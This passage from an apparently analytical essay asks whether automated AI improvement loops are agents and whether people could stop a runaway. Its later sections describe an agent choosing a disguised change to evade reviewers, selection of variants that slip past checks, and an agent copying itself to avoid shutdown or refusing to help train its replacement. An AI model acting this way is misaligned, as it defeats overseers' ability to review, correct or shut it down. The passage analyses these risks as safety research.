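The howling microphone is not an agent under any of these definitions. The strength of the sound after each trip around the loop is enough to predict everything it does, and neither the microphone nor the amplifier searches for anything. If a louder sound began to affect the room differently, the amplifier would keep strengthening whatever reached it.

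The second case comes from the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher, who proposed in the early twentieth century that a preference and the trait it favours can drive each other to extremes. Suppose some peahens prefer peacocks with long tails. Their sons tend to inherit long tails and their daughters tend to inherit the preference, so the two spread together. As the preference becomes more common, longer tails attract more mates. Tails can keep getting longer over generations, even after they begin to endanger the birds, until the harm to survival outweighs the advantage in mating. This resembles a tuning loop in which the judge changes along with the systems it judges.

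Peahens choose their own mates, but the trend toward longer tails isn't any bird's choice. Treating the species as an agent trying to survive would lead to the wrong prediction, because the tails become dangerous. The causal test gives a different answer if it covers many generations. If long tails started to repel peahens, long-tailed males would have fewer offspring and tails would get shorter. The population would adapt, even though no bird could change the tail it inherited.

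Population-based training, the third case, is an outer loop that replaces its worst models with copies of its best. If high learning rates stopped helping and began to ruin models, the loop would replace those models with copies of ones that had lower rates, so it passes the causal test. A finished model with frozen weights generally fails that test. The loop is also an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because it searches through settings and weights using a score stored in the program. But the basic version has no model of how a setting will affect the score, so it doesn't meet the extra condition in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*. TPE comes closer, since it uses past trials to estimate which values will do well.

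The fourth case is a language-model research agent. Describing it as trying to lower the validation loss helps predict what it will do. The whole agent program searches for better code, but that doesn't show whether the language model runs its own search inside its network. The agent passes the causal test if it reads its results and changes its approach when they get worse, but not all agents do this reliably. In an experiment Salvaggio reports, AI agents received research questions from unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the work. The agents did not respond to feedback or change course when an approach was clearly failing.

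| Case | Is it useful to treat it as an agent? | Does it search for something that meets a stored objective? | Does it pass the causal test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howling microphone | No | No | No |
| Runaway sexual selection | Only as a loose shorthand | No, nothing stores the objective | The population does over generations, one bird's tail doesn't |
| Population-based training | Often | Yes, it searches for a higher score | The loop does, the frozen model generally doesn't |
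| Language-model research agent | Yes | The agent program does, the model inside it may not | Yes, if it adapts to its results |

The table makes the words "without agency" hard to defend. In the experiment by Krueger and colleagues, short-sighted learners began to cooperate, giving up immediate reward, once population-based training started to copy the best of them. None of the learners had to plan for this. But if cooperating had stopped making the next step more rewarding, the outer loop would not have favoured it, so the outer loop is an agent under the causal test. Even random search passes this test, because it would return a different learning rate if the losses were different.

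Looking at only one part of a system can also hide this kind of influence. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommender designed not to manipulate its users, which optimises for the clicks predicted by a model of the user rather than actual clicks. Researchers had earlier judged this design safe. But if the user model learned from people's past behaviour, a change in how recommendations affect opinions would alter the predictions and therefore the recommendations. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such a system can influence people in a goal-directed way.

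Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether a system is an agent always depends on choices made by the observer. They start from four conditions, which are that an agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. An observer has to decide how to apply each one. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees", so somebody has to decide which goals are meaningful. In tuning, an observer could draw the boundary around a trained model, the program that trains it, or a whole company, including the engineers who decide to continue.

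*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. Either way, two engineers could agree on every fact about a tuning loop and still disagree about whether it is an agent. The runaway argument avoids this dispute if it claims only that nothing in the loop has to foresee the runaway or plan to keep it going. Neither population-based training nor Fisher's process requires such foresight or planning.

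### Whether a loop would stay free of agents

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* describes AI improvement as spread over many separate systems, with agents among the products of AI research rather than what drives it. Drexler also argues that people can guide and monitor this research from outside its fastest loops. He thus accepts the feedback that the runaway argument describes but doesn't think it has to escape human control.

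Drexler allows that agents could become part of the process. The 2019 report says there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents" and warns that connected services could start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler's review of the report four years later, adds that language models may have made general-purpose agents easier to build than expected. It also says that selection can produce system-level tendencies resembling goals, such as acquiring resources, even if every service has only limited goals.

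Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, looks for the cause of a runaway in the relationships between companies. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he describes processes that tend to reach the same result whichever participants carry out each step. For example, if one person wanders off from a group walking to a restaurant, the others keep going, and somebody else can take the lead without changing the destination. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, says in a comment posted as tkgilbert that roles such as producer and consumer explain these processes better than the people or firms that fill them.

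Critch's main story begins with software that helps managers run companies. Firms that automate more of their decisions work faster, so the others have to follow or fall behind. Eventually the automated firms trade mostly with one another, and people can no longer understand or stop them. In another version, engineering is automated before management, but the outcome is the same. Critch treats competitive pressure as a control loop that keeps the process on course, but declines to call the process an agent because the label would confuse more than it would help.

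The story shows how a runaway could happen without one system in charge, but it doesn't show that the pressure would be strong enough to cause one. It also doesn't explain why automated firms that served their owners well would not warn them or help them negotiate a slowdown. The owners might fail to reach an agreement even if every system followed its instructions. Making each system more obedient might not prevent this, because the failure would be one of cooperation between people.

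*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by Gwern, gives a reason to doubt that a loop built from simple tools would continue to use only tools. A tool AI gives people information and leaves the action to them, as a map service does when it suggests a route. Gwern argues that agents have two advantages over tools. They act without waiting for a person, and they can learn more efficiently because they choose what data to study, how long to compute and which hyperparameters to use. Gwern adds that an agent should do at least as well as a tool, because it can always give its answer and take no other action.

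The last argument shows only what an ideal agent could do. Gwern acknowledges that agents can be harder to build and need much more computing to train. Agents clearly beat TPE in *Auto-Research Arena*, where they could redesign the program, but not when they could only choose settings from a list. Gwern's argument is therefore more convincing for open-ended research than for choosing a learning rate. Gwern also counts choosing a learning rate as an action, so in that sense every tuner already has a little agency.

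*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, similarly argues that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents, and that companies want this for business reasons.

Hubinger and colleagues describe how goals could appear without anyone choosing to build an agent. Training searches for a model that does well on a task, and the model it finds may itself work by searching for good plans. They call such a model a mesa-optimiser. The tuner is one level above the training process, and the mesa-optimiser is one level below. The model's own objective can differ from the score used in training. Suppose the task is to reach the door in a maze, and every door in the training mazes is red. A model that heads for doors and one that heads for red objects will score equally well. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the second model will skilfully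 find its way to the red objects instead of the door.

An outer loop could therefore start without a planner and produce one because planning raises the score. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that researchers understood very poorly when this would happen, so their argument shows only that it is possible, not that it is likely. Even so, checking the first model for goals of its own is not enough, because the loop may select a later model that has them.

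### People can stop the loop

A natural objection is that people keep all these loops running. They pay for the chips and electricity, start the jobs and decide whether the next model replaces the last. They can switch a loop off if no machine plans to stop them. OpenAI did something similar when it paused reinforcement learning on its newest models.

One reply is that human checks hold the loop back more as the rest of it speeds up. Gwern argues this about automated trading, where Amdahl's law means that the time a person takes limits the speed of every decision. Gwern also cites chess contests in which people played with computer help. Strong players at first chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 human mistakes, sometimes just a wrong click, were deciding more and more games.

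Suppose that a tuning loop waits for an eight-hour review after every trial:

| Length of a trial | Trial plus review | Speed-up from dropping the review |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 16 hours | 2 times |
| 1 hour | 9 hours | 9 times |
| 5 minutes | 8 hours 5 minutes | 97 times |

A company can review trials in batches instead of one at a time. If each trial takes five minutes and an eight-hour review follows every hundred trials, dropping the review would make the loop only about twice as fast. The time that checking takes therefore explains why people stop approving individual experiments, but it is a much weaker reason to let a new model take over as tuner without approval.

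Competition makes a pause even harder to accept, because a company that pauses may lose customers to one that doesn't, and the improvement continues elsewhere. Critch concludes that shutting down one AI system or one company may not be enough, and might even be harder than changing the conditions under which they all compete. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in a newsletter that about 1,337 AI industry employees have asked the United States to help them pace AI progress.

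These replies explain why people might not stop a loop, but they don't show that people can't. OpenAI's pause came despite strong competition, and Critch notes that rivalry has sometimes raised safety standards as well as lowered them. The objection therefore defeats the claim that a runaway is inevitable. A runaway could still happen if every company continues because it expects the others to, even if all of them would prefer to slow down together. It would not require agency in the machines, but it would depend on human decisions to keep the loop running.

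### What agency would add

A runaway would be harder to correct if the machines had agency. Turning down the volume stops feedback between a microphone and a speaker, but a system that plans ahead could anticipate a correction and act to avoid it.

Kenton and colleagues analyse an agent whose decisions a person can override. If the agent knows how the overrides work, its best plan generally takes them into account. Suppose a research agent earns 10 points for a change, but reviewers block the change half the time, so trying it earns 5 points on average. A disguised version earns only 8 points, but the reviewers never notice it. An agent that maximises its points will choose the disguised version. If the reviewers learned to recognise the disguise, the agent would have a reason to look for another one.

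Selection can produce the same behaviour without a plan. If a loop tries many variants and one happens to evade a check, that variant scores well and the loop builds on it. But the loop has to generate and test such a variant first. It can learn to get past a test that is repeated often, but it can't learn from a shutdown, because no later generation follows. An agent could use its general knowledge to predict a shutdown and prepare for it, for example by copying itself to another computer, even if it had never experienced one.

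A company that shows none of its models plans this way would still have to watch for drift and growth, but it could expect its off switch to work. If it can't rule out such planning, it needs to test the switch and keep the models from altering it.

Agency could also slow the loop down. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) questions the common assumption that a capable system with goals would naturally try to improve itself. One reason for doubt is that a more capable successor might not share those goals, the same problem people face when they build AI. An agent with this concern might refuse to help train its replacement. In a 2026 version of the argument, Salib warns that AI could still do great harm without improving itself, for instance by hacking or by deceiving people for its own ends.
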